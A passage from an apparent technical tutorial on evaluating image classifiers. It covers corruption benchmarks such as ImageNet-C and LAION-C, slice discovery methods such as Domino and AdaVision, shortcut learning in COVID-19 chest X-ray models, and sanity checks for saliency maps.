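where x and x′ are the clean and corrupted images and z and z′ are the filter's outputs. The share of filters with low sensitivity fell steadily from the first layers to the last.

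To test whether sensitivity affects the network's answers, the researchers ranked the first-stage filters by sensitivity, switched off half of them, and trained a new final layer on clean images. The network lost less accuracy on corrupted images when it kept the less sensitive half. The comparison covers only the loss in accuracy, which can also be small because a network does poorly on clean images, so it is weaker evidence than the accuracy on corrupted images would be.

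Their training method, S&D, uses the same idea. Between rounds of training, it keeps the filters with the most stable outputs and replaces the rest with shuffled, flipped or transposed copies of the stable ones. It lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 72.4%, but also reduced clean accuracy by 1.2 points.

### Searching for the worst fog

A tester with white-box access can use gradients to search for the most damaging version of a corruption. A fog program, for example, uses random numbers to set where the fog is thick or thin. ImageNet-C draws these numbers once per picture. The tester can instead compute how the loss changes with each number and adjust the numbers within the program's limits to raise the loss, much as PGD adjusts pixels.

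In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built four new attacks, including versions of fog and snow. They found that the defences of the time gave little protection against attacks the models had not been trained on.

If a classifier recognises the car in a picture under 95 of 100 random fog patterns, its average accuracy on that picture is 95%. In a worst-case search, the picture counts as a failure if the search finds any of the other five patterns. The search therefore exposes rare failures that random sampling would miss, but it doesn't measure how often they would occur. Optimised fog may also have patterns that no real weather produces.

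### When training resembles the test

Developers often train on altered pictures, and some alterations look much like the ImageNet-C corruptions even when they have different names. A good score may therefore not show that a model copes with unfamiliar conditions, since training on one alteration can fail to help with others. Studies that Hendrycks and Dietterich cite found that training on one kind of blur did not prepare a network for other kinds, and *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* mentions evidence that training with Gaussian noise makes models worse on images with fog or altered contrast.

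Mintun, Kirillov and Xie responded in 2021 with ImageNet-C-bar, a set of corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C. They found that several popular training methods helped much less on the new set. The table shows more recent measurements by Yang and colleagues. AugMix is a training method that blends several altered copies of each picture, and ImageNet-3DCC is a set with more realistic geometry, described below. The last three columns give mCE.

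| Model | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-3DCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.7% | 76.7% | 79.4% | 73.2% |
| ResNet-50 with S&D | 74.5% | 72.4% | 78.2% | 71.3% |
| AugMix | 76.2% | 72.8% | 74.8% | 70.3% |
| AugMix with S&D | 74.9% | 68.1% | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 80.7% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 62.3% |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern training | 84.0% | 53.6% | 53.1% | 53.1% |

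The criticism applies to some methods more than others. The AugMix model beat the plain ResNet-50 by 3.9 points on ImageNet-C and 4.6 on ImageNet-C-bar, so its advantage held on both. Adding S&D to AugMix improved the ImageNet-C score by 4.7 points but made the ImageNet-C-bar score slightly worse. Yang and colleagues report an average over several benchmarks, which hides this difference. S&D picks filters by comparing clean images with altered ones, so it may favour filters that suit those alterations, although the researchers report gains with several kinds of alteration.

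### Corruptions that web-trained models have already seen

When a model learns from billions of web pictures, its developers can't easily tell which corruptions the training data contained. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web pictures, and easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and heavily compressed examples. A model trained on such data may do well on ImageNet-C because it has already been trained on similar corruptions.

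The test uses six distortions that should be very rare on the web. They rebuild a picture as a mosaic of small unrelated photographs, break it into bent vertical lines, add digital glitches, cover it with geometric shapes, cover it with stickers cut from other images, or change its brightness in a checkerboard pattern. Each distortion has five intensities. Applying them to 273 pictures in each of 16 broad classes, such as "dog" and "boat", makes about 131,000 distorted images.

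To check that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C, the researchers compared the statistics of each set's image features with those of LAION, using FID, a measure that grows as two collections differ more. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. They also note that models do worse on LAION-C, but this is weak evidence of novelty because they set the highest intensity so that either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess.

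A distortion that destroys the object would make a useless test, so the researchers checked for this by training one large model on 336,000 ImageNet training pictures with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 88.2% to 97.8% on checkerboards. The distorted pictures must therefore still contain usable information, though perhaps not information a person would use.

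Nineteen people also took the test in a laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class. The best of 58 models roughly matched the best person on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, and did much better on stickers, shapes and checkerboards. People still beat every model on the most intense vertical lines.

The models did not make the same mistakes as people. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency, κ, which is the agreement beyond what chance would produce:

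κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a person and a model are each right on 80% of pictures, by chance they would both be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, and so agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. The values in the study ranged from 0 to 0.4. The researchers think the best models probably use background pixels among other cues, which would help when a sticker hides the object.

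The best web-trained models did not do badly on distortions that hardly exist online, which suggests that familiarity with blur and noise is not the whole reason for recent progress. This partly answers the criticism that motivated the benchmark.

### Severity 5 and the missing object

Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their corruptions as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing". If the heaviest fog completely hides a bird, a wrong answer does not reveal a weakness in the classifier. Averaging over severities mixes such cases with images that can still be recognized.

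The 36-model study by Zimmerli and colleagues suggests that most pictures are still recognisable at severity 5. They compared four CLIP models, which learn from pictures and their captions, and reported that the models had the same architecture but different training data. At severity 1, the corruptions caused errors on 5.4% to 10.4% of the pictures that each model had classified correctly when clean. At severity 5, the range was 29.6% to 51.6%. The best model still recognised about 70% of its pictures at severity 5, so the corruptions can't have completely erased the objects in them. Some of the remaining 30% may be unrecognisable to anyone, but only a test with people would show how many.

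An owner can handle this by reporting each severity separately and asking a few people to classify a sample of the heaviest cases.

### Synthetic effects and real cameras

ImageNet-C's programs alter a flat picture without using information about distance. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and an out-of-focus camera blurs objects according to their distance. ImageNet-3DCC, by Kar and colleagues (2022), uses estimates of depth to imitate such effects. In the table above, the six models rank in the same order on both sets, apart from small differences between ResNet-50 with S&D and AugMix. The simpler fog and blur thus seem good enough for broad comparisons between models. But computer programs generated both sets, so their agreement does not show that either predicts accuracy on photographs taken on a real foggy road.

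Becker, Weiss and colleagues argue in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) that names and severity numbers also mislead. They classify every degradation by its cause (the environment, the lens and sensor, the processing software, or data transfer) and separately by its visible effect. Defocus, camera movement and excessive software smoothing all produce blur, but with different spatial patterns and in different circumstances, so a model that withstands one may fail on another.

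Severity numbers have no fixed meaning either. Two widely used programs both offer "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5, and the same level gives visibly different amounts of blur. Becker and colleagues therefore measure the actual strength of each level by comparing corrupted pictures with their originals. One of their three measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀( 255² / mean squared change in pixel value )

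If noise typically changes pixel values by 10 brightness steps, the mean squared change is 100 and the ratio is about 28 decibels. Stronger noise gives a lower ratio. Even within ImageNet-C, the researchers found that the measured strength of corruptions did not rise evenly with severity. They tested their framework on programs that locate objects in pictures, not on classifiers, but their measurements of the corruptions apply to both.

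ImageNet-C leaves out some common problems. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) notes that it has no occlusions, translations or rotations. ImageNet-P includes translations and rotations, but only in very small steps.

### Larger models and more data

Zimmerli and colleagues also asked whether size improves robustness. Their main score is the average attack success rate over six categories of change: random colour changes, two kinds of geometric mask, objects moved to artificial backgrounds, artistic renditions, and ImageNet-C. Only one of the six is ImageNet-C, so the score is not a measure of corruption robustness.

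On this score, a model with ten times as much training data had a success rate 3.2 points lower on average, and a model with ten times as many parameters had one 13.4 points lower. Because large models usually train on large datasets, the researchers then fitted both at once:

success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters)

After accounting for model size, ten times more data added only about half a point. But the number of images is a poor indicator of what they contain. The four CLIP models above differed by 22 points at severity 5, and their ranking did not simply follow training set size.

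DINOv2-G, which learned from 142 million selected pictures without labels, had the lowest success rate, 10.3%. The researchers' formula based on model size alone predicts about 20% for a network with 1.14 billion parameters, so size does not explain its whole lead. They credit the careful selection of its data, which is plausible but unproven because DINOv2 also learns differently from the other models. SigLIP2, which is almost the same size but used about 155 times as many pictures, came close to DINOv2-G's result.

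Success rates fell only moderately on the ImageNet-C category as training sets grew, but much more steeply on artistic renditions. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that web collections contain plenty of art but few ordinary corruptions. Li and colleagues easily found those corruptions in LAION, but neither study measured how common they are.

Six people and five of the models were compared on pictures covered with geometric masks, not ImageNet-C corruptions. Each person sorted 25 pictures per masking level into ten classes with no time limit. Under the strongest mask, people still averaged above 93% accuracy, while the best models reached about 87%. But on LAION-C's geometric shapes, the best model easily beat the best person. The people in that study had only seconds to answer, and the researchers picked the best of 58 models, so neither result is enough to tell whether people or models are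 more robust in general.

### Attack robustness and corruption robustness

Training a model to withstand attacks does not always help it classify corrupted images. In 2019, Mu and Gilmer released MNIST-C, which applies 15 corruptions, including fog, stripes and rotation, to the MNIST digits. They found that several published defences against attacks made models significantly worse on the corrupted digits. This may happen in models with threshold filters, such as the MNIST challenge model, because fog can brighten the whole background past the threshold.

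A defence that fails against deliberate attacks can still make a classifier more stable under ordinary image changes. Adversarial Logit Pairing trains a network to give similar logits for a clean picture and an attacked copy. Other researchers had already broken it as a defence when Hendrycks and Dietterich tested it on a small version of ImageNet-P. The trained network changed its predictions about 41% less often than the original. An owner therefore has to test a model with both deliberate attacks and ordinary image changes.

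### A corruption test for mango leaves

An owner can apply the published corruption programs to any collection of images. *From Code to Field* (de Andrade, dos Santos and colleagues, 2025) used them to test five networks that diagnose diseases in mango leaves. The dataset had 4,000 photographs in eight classes, seven for diseases and one for healthy leaves. The study applied all 19 ImageNet-C corruptions, including the four meant for tuning, at five severities, and used ResNet-101 as the reference model instead of AlexNet.

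| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN | 0.5% | 48.9% | 134.7% |
| VGG-16 | 0.6% | 63.4% | 175.2% |
| Xception | 2.1% | 94.5% | 260.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.9% | 105.3% | 135.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 31.9% | 100% | 100% |

LCNN, a small network designed for this task, has the best mCE but a worse relative mCE than the reference. Its accuracy fell more steeply because it diagnosed nearly all the clean leaves correctly, while ResNet-101 misdiagnosed almost a third of them and had less accuracy to lose. A grower would still be better off with LCNN on average.

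The average still hides serious weaknesses. LCNN's corruption error was only 2% for pixelation and 5% for elastic stretching, but it was 112% for saturation, 114% for fog and 116% for contrast, which is worse than the poorest classifier in the study. Light and colour are likely to vary when farmers photograph leaves outdoors, so a developer who looked only at the mCE could release LCNN without noticing its most relevant fault.

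de Andrade and colleagues suggest that small specialised networks may suit this work better than large ones. Five networks are too few to support that, and the two ResNets were so inaccurate on clean leaves that their training probably went wrong. The clean error rates also look too good. On a separate set of held-out photographs, LCNN was 97% accurate and VGG-16 95%, compared with 99.5% and 99.4% in the corruption test. The researchers corrupted all 4,000 photographs and do not say that they left out the ones used for training, which would explain the difference. They also had no photographs taken under poor conditions in an orchard, so nobody has checked whether the ranking holds there.

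## Domino and the search for groups of images a model gets wrong

The mango-leaf researchers could measure accuracy in fog because they had added the fog themselves and knew which images contained it. Test sets have no labels for most groups of images, such as birds seen from behind or cars photographed through a window.

A failing group may also be hard to notice among the errors. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on 10,000 images, so it makes 500 errors. If it is only 40% accurate on a group of 200 images, that group accounts for 120 of the errors, and accuracy on the other 9,800 images is 96.1%. A developer who looks at 20 random errors will see about five from the group, mixed with about 15 unrelated ones.

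Slice discovery methods automatically search for groups of images a model gets wrong. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes one that researchers still use as a standard of comparison. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) ran five methods on ordinary classifiers in *CB-SLICE*, and Domino was the most precise on three of four datasets, though it led by only one point on one of them. Their own method did better, but it works only on a special kind of classifier.

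### How Domino groups the errors

Domino needs labelled images that the classifier did not train on, and the classifier's predictions for them. It works in four steps:

1. Embed each image. CLIP, an image-text model, turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. It does the same for text, so a picture of snow and the word "snow" get similar embeddings.
2. Sort the images into 25 clusters by embedding, correct label and prediction together.
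3. Rank the clusters by how far the predictions differ from the labels.
4. Find a phrase that describes each of the worst clusters.

For the second step, Domino fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several overlapping groups. Within a cluster, the embeddings follow a bell curve around a centre, and each label and each prediction has its own frequency. The program adjusts the clusters to maximise

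Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

The outer sum runs over images and the inner sum over clusters. Sⱼ is cluster *j*, z is an image's embedding, y is its correct label, and ŷ is the model's prediction. γ sets how much the labels and predictions count compared with appearance.

Suppose the classifier misses a bird, and two clusters of equal size contain equally many birds. The image's appearance fits cluster A twice as well as cluster B, but "no bird" makes up 50% of the predictions in A and 90% in B. With γ = 1, A fits better because it scores 2 × 0.5 = 1, while B scores 0.9. Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10, which gives A a score of 2 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.002 and B a score of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so the image joins the cluster with more missed birds. They advise lowering γ if the clusters look incoherent and raising it if they contain too few errors.

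To rank a cluster, Domino adds up the differences between each class's share of the labels and its share of the predictions. If 90% of the images in a cluster show birds but the classifier predicts birds for only 20%, the score is 0.7 for birds plus 0.7 for non-birds, or 1.4. But errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a cluster where half the images show birds would score 0 even if the classifier was wrong on every image. Domino makes such mixtures less likely by starting each cluster mostly from images with the same combination of label and prediction.

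To describe a cluster, Domino averages its embeddings and subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class. It then picks the phrase whose embedding has the highest dot product with the result, which is found by multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products. For example, with embeddings of only two numbers, a cluster of snowy cars might average (0.6, 0.5) and all cars (0.6, 0.1). If "car" is (0.9, 0.1) and "snow" is (0.1, 0.9), the cluster's average has a higher dot product with "car" (0.59) than with "snow" (0.51). Subtracting the average for all cars leaves (0, 0.4), which has a higher dot product with "snow" (0.36) than with "car" (0.04). In the ImageNet tests, the candidate phrases were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most common words on English Wikipedia.

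### Using the classifier's own activations

None of these steps requires white-box access. An owner who has it can replace the CLIP embeddings with the classifier's final-layer activations, as several earlier methods did. The clusters then depend on how the classifier represents the images, so the search can find different failures.

On natural images, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that CLIP embeddings were nearly 15 percentage points more precise than activations. The gap was much smaller when the classifier failed because it relied on a shortcut. If a model recognises birds partly by the sky behind them, its activations contain information about sky, so birds without sky can form their own cluster. But if the model never learned to tell a rare kind of bird from the others, its activations may not separate that kind either. The pattern was similar for chest X-rays. Activations did worst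 on rare groups and groups with wrong training labels, but nearly as well as image-text embeddings on shortcuts.

An owner can therefore run the search with both kinds of embedding. For shortcuts, a simpler method often works. The researchers divided the natural images by correct label and prediction, with all missed birds in one group and all false alarms in another, and recovered the shortcut slices more precisely than with the mixture model.

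*DEXTER* (2025) also uses white-box access. Without any training images, it searches for the words that most strongly activate a chosen class in the classifier, then uses CLIP to find the test images closest to those words. In the paper's tests, it improved accuracy on the worst slice more than earlier methods did on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and about as much on a set of bird pictures.

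### Slices planted in advance

To measure how often a method succeeds, the tester has to know which slices the model does badly on. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore built 1,235 test cases, each with a dataset, a model trained on it, and at least one known slice on which the model did badly. Of these, 984 used ordinary photographs, 221 chest X-rays and 30 recordings of brain activity.

They created the slices in three ways. For rare slices, they limited a subgroup to between 1% and 10% of its class in the training data. For correlation slices, they selected the data so that the label had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 with another property. For noisy-label slices, they mislabeled up to 30% of a subgroup. They kept a trained model only if its accuracy was at least ten points lower on the slice than elsewhere.

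Domino recovered 36% of the planted slices, while earlier methods recovered at most 23%. In the photograph tests, it ranked the slice's exact name or a synonym first in 34.7% of cases with rare slices, 41.0% with correlation slices and 39.0% with noisy labels. The name was among the first ten phrases about half the time.

Some of the misses may not be real failures, because a trained model can have other weak groups that nobody planted, and finding them does not count toward a method's score. To check for this, the researchers also simulated predictions with random errors everywhere except in the planted slice, and Domino usually did better on these. But the scoring is also lenient, because it uses only the returned cluster that best matches the planted slice, and an owner without slice labels would not know which cluster that was.

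*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) repeated the comparison on 886 public cases from the Domino project. Its own method was usually the most precise, with Domino second.

### Newer methods and what they need to know

CB-SLICE, by Konforti and colleagues, works on concept bottleneck models. These models first predict properties a person can name, such as "lake background" or "medium size", and then predict the class from those properties alone. To find the properties behind the errors, CB-SLICE sets each one to "present" and then to "absent" and measures how much the class probabilities change. It then clusters the misclassified images by the logits of the most influential properties.

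The table compares it with Domino. The first figure in each cell is the share of a cluster's ten most typical images that belong to the planted slice, and the second is the share of all images in the cluster that belong to it.

| Dataset | Domino, ordinary classifier | Domino, concept model | CB-SLICE, concept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 53% / 5% | 62% / 24% | 83% / 76% |
| CelebA | 61% / 49% | 64% / 53% | 84% / 66% |
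| MetaShift | 75% / 58% | 86% / 40% | 91% / 86% |
| MNIST-Sum | 44% / 14% | 41% / 2% | 100% / 95% |

In Waterbirds, most water birds appear on water and most land birds on land, and the planted slices are the exceptions. On the ordinary classifier, about half of the top ten images in Domino's best cluster came from the right slice, but almost none of the rest of the cluster did. A developer who looks only at the top ten could badly misjudge the cluster.

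CB-SLICE had two advantages in this test. It clusters only misclassified images, while Domino's clusters also contain correctly classified ones, which lowers the second figure. More importantly, CB-SLICE's models learned from labels for the properties that defined the planted slices, such as the background in Waterbirds, so the results do not show that it would find a slice whose defining property nobody had labelled. An owner with an ordinary classifier would also have to train a concept model, which might make different mistakes from the classifier.

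The method's explanations are more informative, however, because they come from the model's own calculations. In one Waterbirds cluster, the model mistook land birds for water birds mainly because it wrongly predicted "medium size", and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. The background alone did not explain the errors, since the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. Descriptions from an outside model can be wrong. Domino's description of a cluster of misclassified pictures of women, for example, included the word "man".

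According to *GH-ESD* (2025), existing benchmarks mostly test whole-image classification with simplified misleading cues, such as those in Waterbirds. Methods that score well on them may not do as well on failures that arise naturally.

### Whether people draw the right conclusion

A cluster is useful only if the owner can work out what its images have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether 15 computer science students could do this for a network that detects objects in everyday photographs. The researchers did not plant any failures in the network.

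The researchers prepared 60 groups of pictures in which the network often missed an airplane, train, giraffe, pair of skis or piece of broccoli. Twenty groups came from Domino, 20 came from another method called PlaneSpot, and 20 were random collections of errors. Three students saw each group, without being told where it came from, and wrote down what kind of picture they thought the network failed on. Their 180 hypotheses included "broccoli on pizza".

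The researchers then looked for pictures that matched each description, whether or not the network had got them right, and measured

gap = accuracy on the object overall − accuracy on pictures matching the description

A hypothesis counted as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. The researchers left out 44 hypotheses because they found fewer than 15 matching pictures for each. Among the remaining 136, 73% of the hypotheses from Domino were correct, compared with 49% of those from PlaneSpot and 35% of those from random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

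Domino therefore helped, but more than a quarter of the hypotheses it led to were wrong, and these weren't easy to spot. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures shown matched a student's description, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses from the two methods. The students also often interpreted the same group differently. All three agreed on only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three gave different answers on 30%.

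### Why a bad cluster may mean nothing

Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods produce misleading clusters because they select for errors. Suppose a network detects 80% of all giraffes and also 80% of the giraffes in 300 pictures with trees. It misses 60 of those 300. If a method groups 20 of the misses into one cluster, the cluster has 0% accuracy and all its pictures contain trees, even though the network detects giraffes equally well with or without trees.

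Chance can produce the same result. Suppose a model's errors are completely random, its accuracy is 95%, and a program checks 1,000 separate groups of 20 images. The average group will have one error, but about 16 groups will have at least four, for an accuracy of 80% or less, even though the model has no weak groups. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) warned that this happens most with small samples.

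Testing the suspicious groups on new images solves most of this problem. If the tester collects 20 new images for each of those 16 groups, the groups will again average one error each. A group with a true accuracy of 40% would average 12 errors.

*SubROC* (2025) uses a stricter procedure for two-class classifiers. It searches for weak groups in one part of the data and tests them on another. For each group, it draws 1,000 random sets of the same size and class balance, and counts how many look at least as unusual as the group. If only 3 do, chance alone is unlikely to explain the group. Because the search may suggest many groups, the method also applies a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among those it reports.

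With images, the tester also has to decide which new pictures belong to the group without using the model's predictions. If the tester used Domino's clusters to assign new images partly by prediction, the clusters would collect errors again, and the group would look bad for the same reason as before. A written description avoids this because a person can apply it without knowing what the model predicted. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) also compares images of the same class with and without the suspected property. Otherwise, a group could look weak just because it contains more of a difficult class.

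### Finding new photographs

The test set may not contain suitable new images, especially for rare groups. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) presents AdaVision, a program that finds such images in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion web pictures with text.

In AdaVision, the user types a description, such as "stop sign", and CLIP finds matching pictures. The user then marks whether the model got each picture right or wrong, or marks the picture as off topic. In the next round, AdaVision searches near a blend of the text embedding and the embeddings of earlier failures. If several failures involved snow, it will find more snowy stop signs, and the user can narrow the description. The language model GPT-3 suggests other descriptions to try. In a study with 40 people, users found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision as with a search by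 text alone.

The researchers also compared AdaVision with Domino on six object classes. Each method supplied 30 descriptions, and the researchers collected up to 50 new pictures for each usable description. The table shows the share of these pictures that two classifiers got wrong.

| Pictures | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Web pictures of the object in general | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| ImageNet validation images | 11.5% | 23.7% |
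| Domino, descriptions from BERT | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, descriptions from OFA | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that models fail on Domino's groups at close to the ordinary rate. This is true if the ordinary rate is measured on ImageNet images, but that rate includes cases where the model names a different object that is also in the picture, and the rates for the new web pictures do not. The stronger model, ViT-H/14, failed on Domino's groups about 5.5 to 6.5 times as often as on general web pictures of the same objects, though the groups were still far less useful than AdaVision's. The table also leaves out the 62% of BERT descriptions and 33% of OFA descriptions that made no sense or described the wrong object, such as "a photo of setup by banana".

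Domino did better in the student experiment, perhaps because people wrote those descriptions after looking at the pictures. The network in that experiment was also weaker, so there were more real failures to find.

Newly found failures can also help repair the model. The researchers trained ViT-H/14 further on 20 pictures from each AdaVision group, 600 in total. Its accuracy on other pictures from these groups rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, while its accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 88.4%. Training instead on 600 general web pictures of the same objects raised accuracy on the groups to 82.5%, so about half of the improvement did not depend on finding the failures.

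### Testing on generated images

If even the web has few suitable pictures, an image generator can make them. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, used Stable Diffusion, a program that turns text into pictures, to test ImageNet classifiers. Their method, PromptAttack, takes a list of properties that may vary, such as colour, viewpoint, weather and background, and generates pictures of an object with different combinations of them. They found particular kinds of minivan that VGG16 often misclassified as snowploughs and others that ResNet-50 misclassified as police vans.

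The number of combinations grows quickly. Five properties with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. PromptAttack can instead test a smaller set, here 16 combinations, in which every pair of values from different properties appears at least once. This set may miss a failure that occurs only when three particular values are combined.

Generated pictures can mislead the tester by leaving out the requested property, showing a different object, or looking unlike any real photograph. Metzen and colleagues limit the effect of such pictures by scoring each group by its median loss instead of its average. If 40 of 400 generated "minivans" are really pickup trucks, they can raise the average a lot but will barely affect the median. However, the median can also hide a real weakness. If a model is wrong on 40% of the pictures and nearly certain of the right answer on the rest, its median loss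 is close to zero.

The quality of the generator matters more for complex pictures. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) compared three types of generator on five classification tasks in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*. They gradually changed each picture to lower the classifier's confidence in the correct class until it misclassified the picture, then asked people to check the results. Simple generators were good enough for handwritten digits, but diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion produced more valid failures on ImageNet.

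A generator that rarely makes mistakes can still cause many of a classifier's apparent failures. Suppose 10 of 1,000 generated pictures show the wrong object, and the classifier's answer differs from the intended label on all 10. If the classifier also gets 40 of the 990 correct pictures wrong, a fifth of the 50 apparent failures come from the generator's mistakes.

*DILLEMA* (2025) found this effect in practice, using a program that alters ImageNet photographs while trying to keep the object the same. People checked 300 randomly chosen altered pictures and found that 299 still showed the right object. But they judged only 82.7% of the altered pictures that a ResNet-18 misclassified to be valid. An owner who checks only a random sample of generated pictures would therefore greatly underestimate how many of the reported failures are false.

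## Chest X-ray classifiers that learned the wrong features

A shortcut feature is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the model is meant to detect. Slice discovery can miss a model's reliance on a shortcut feature if the feature appears with the class throughout the test set.

In 2020, many research groups reported that their classifiers could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021) tested whether such classifiers had learned to recognise the disease. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, developers had published directions for building their models rather than the trained models. DeGrave's team therefore built hundreds of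 similar models, to which it had full access.

### When the source gives away the label

The team's Dataset I imitated the data used for the published classifiers. Its 112,120 negative X-rays came from one American hospital, and its positive ones came from an online repository of 408 images, most of them cropped from scientific papers. The two sources used different styles of laterality marker, the letter that shows which side of the body is which, and only the repository's images had arrows and other annotations. These differences had nothing to do with the disease, but because every positive image came from the repository, a classifier could score almost perfectly by recognising the source.

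The positive and negative images in Dataset II were collected differently, although the dataset looked safer because all its X-rays came from the same region of Spain. The 96,270 negative images came from one hospital, and the 1,596 positive ones came from several, at a different time. The X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back in 58.1% of the positive images and only 4.7% of the negative ones.

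The researchers trained a network on each dataset, then tested it on held-out images from the same dataset (the internal test) and on images from the other dataset (the external test). They measured performance with AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

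| Training data | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first model lost about half of its performance above the guessing level of 0.5 when tested on the other dataset, and the second lost about 60%. The second result surprised the researchers, who had expected data from a single region to contain fewer shortcuts.

A model can also do worse on data from other sources for reasons besides shortcuts. Most repository images probably showed visible disease, while the positive labels in Dataset II came from laboratory tests, so some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when the researchers counted only X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and it also remained with simpler networks. Differences in scanners or image processing could still have weakened the model's response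 to real signs of disease, much as fog shifts the activations of an ImageNet classifier, so shortcuts may not explain the whole drop.

A good external score can be misleading too, because some shortcuts work in more than one hospital. If men are more likely than women to test positive in both places, a model that recognises sex will beat guessing in both. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could be trained to recognise sex or the direction of the X-ray beam accurately on both datasets. They concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their models' performance, which is plausible, but they did not measure that share directly.

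### Computing a saliency map

An external test can reveal that a model depends on something local without revealing what it is. To find the cue, the researchers used saliency maps, which give each pixel a number for its influence on the model's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient of one class's logit S, instead of the gradient of the loss:

map(x) = ∂S/∂x

The owner can display the sizes of the entries as a heat map.

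The gradient describes only very small changes, so it can miss an important cue. Suppose the COVID-19 logit rises by 10 times a marker's brightness until the brightness reaches 0.5, and then stays flat. If the marker's brightness is 0.8, the gradient is zero, although the marker has added 5 to the logit. Integrated Gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline image x̄, such as a black one, and averaging the gradient along the straight path to the real image:

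map(x) = (x − x̄) · average of ∂S/∂x between x̄ and x

Along the path from 0 to 0.8, the gradient is 10 for the first 0.5 and zero for the rest, so its average is 6.25. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 5, the marker's full contribution.

DeGrave and colleagues used an extension called Expected Gradients, which averages the result over many baselines, in this case COVID-negative X-rays from the training data. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted laterality markers, arrows, the corners of the image or the patient's shoulders. On one positive X-ray, the map highlighted only the diaphragm, which radiologists do not routinely check for COVID-19.

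### Maps that look right with random weights

A heat map can look convincing even if it reflects little of what the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests for this problem. In one, they replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map after each stage. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. This network memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. If a map depends on what a network has learned, both changes should alter it substantially.

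The plain gradient and GradCAM passed both tests. GradCAM makes a coarse map by weighting the channels of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map whatever the weights were. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model.

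With Integrated Gradients, a bird's outline was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, although the signs of the map's values lost their relation to the original almost immediately. Adebayo and colleagues say the outline remains because the method multiplies gradients by the input. With a black baseline, every background pixel of an MNIST digit is zero, so its value in the map is zero whatever the gradient is. Only the digit's strokes can have nonzero values, so even random gradients produce a picture of the digit.

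Expected Gradients, the method used in the X-ray study, also multiplies the gradient by the difference between the image and a baseline. A laterality marker is a bright letter on a dark background, so it could stand out even in the map of an untrained network. DeGrave and colleagues chose the method partly because it provably gives no importance to pixels that don't affect the model's output. But almost every pixel affects the output of a network with random weights, so its map could still look like the X-ray.

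*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a later criticism of the tests, that their results depend on the images. Guided Backpropagation passed a modified test that used pictures with several objects or parts of objects. Passing either version shows only that a map depends on the model's weights, not that changing the highlighted pixels would change the model's answer.

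### Turning negative X-rays into positive ones

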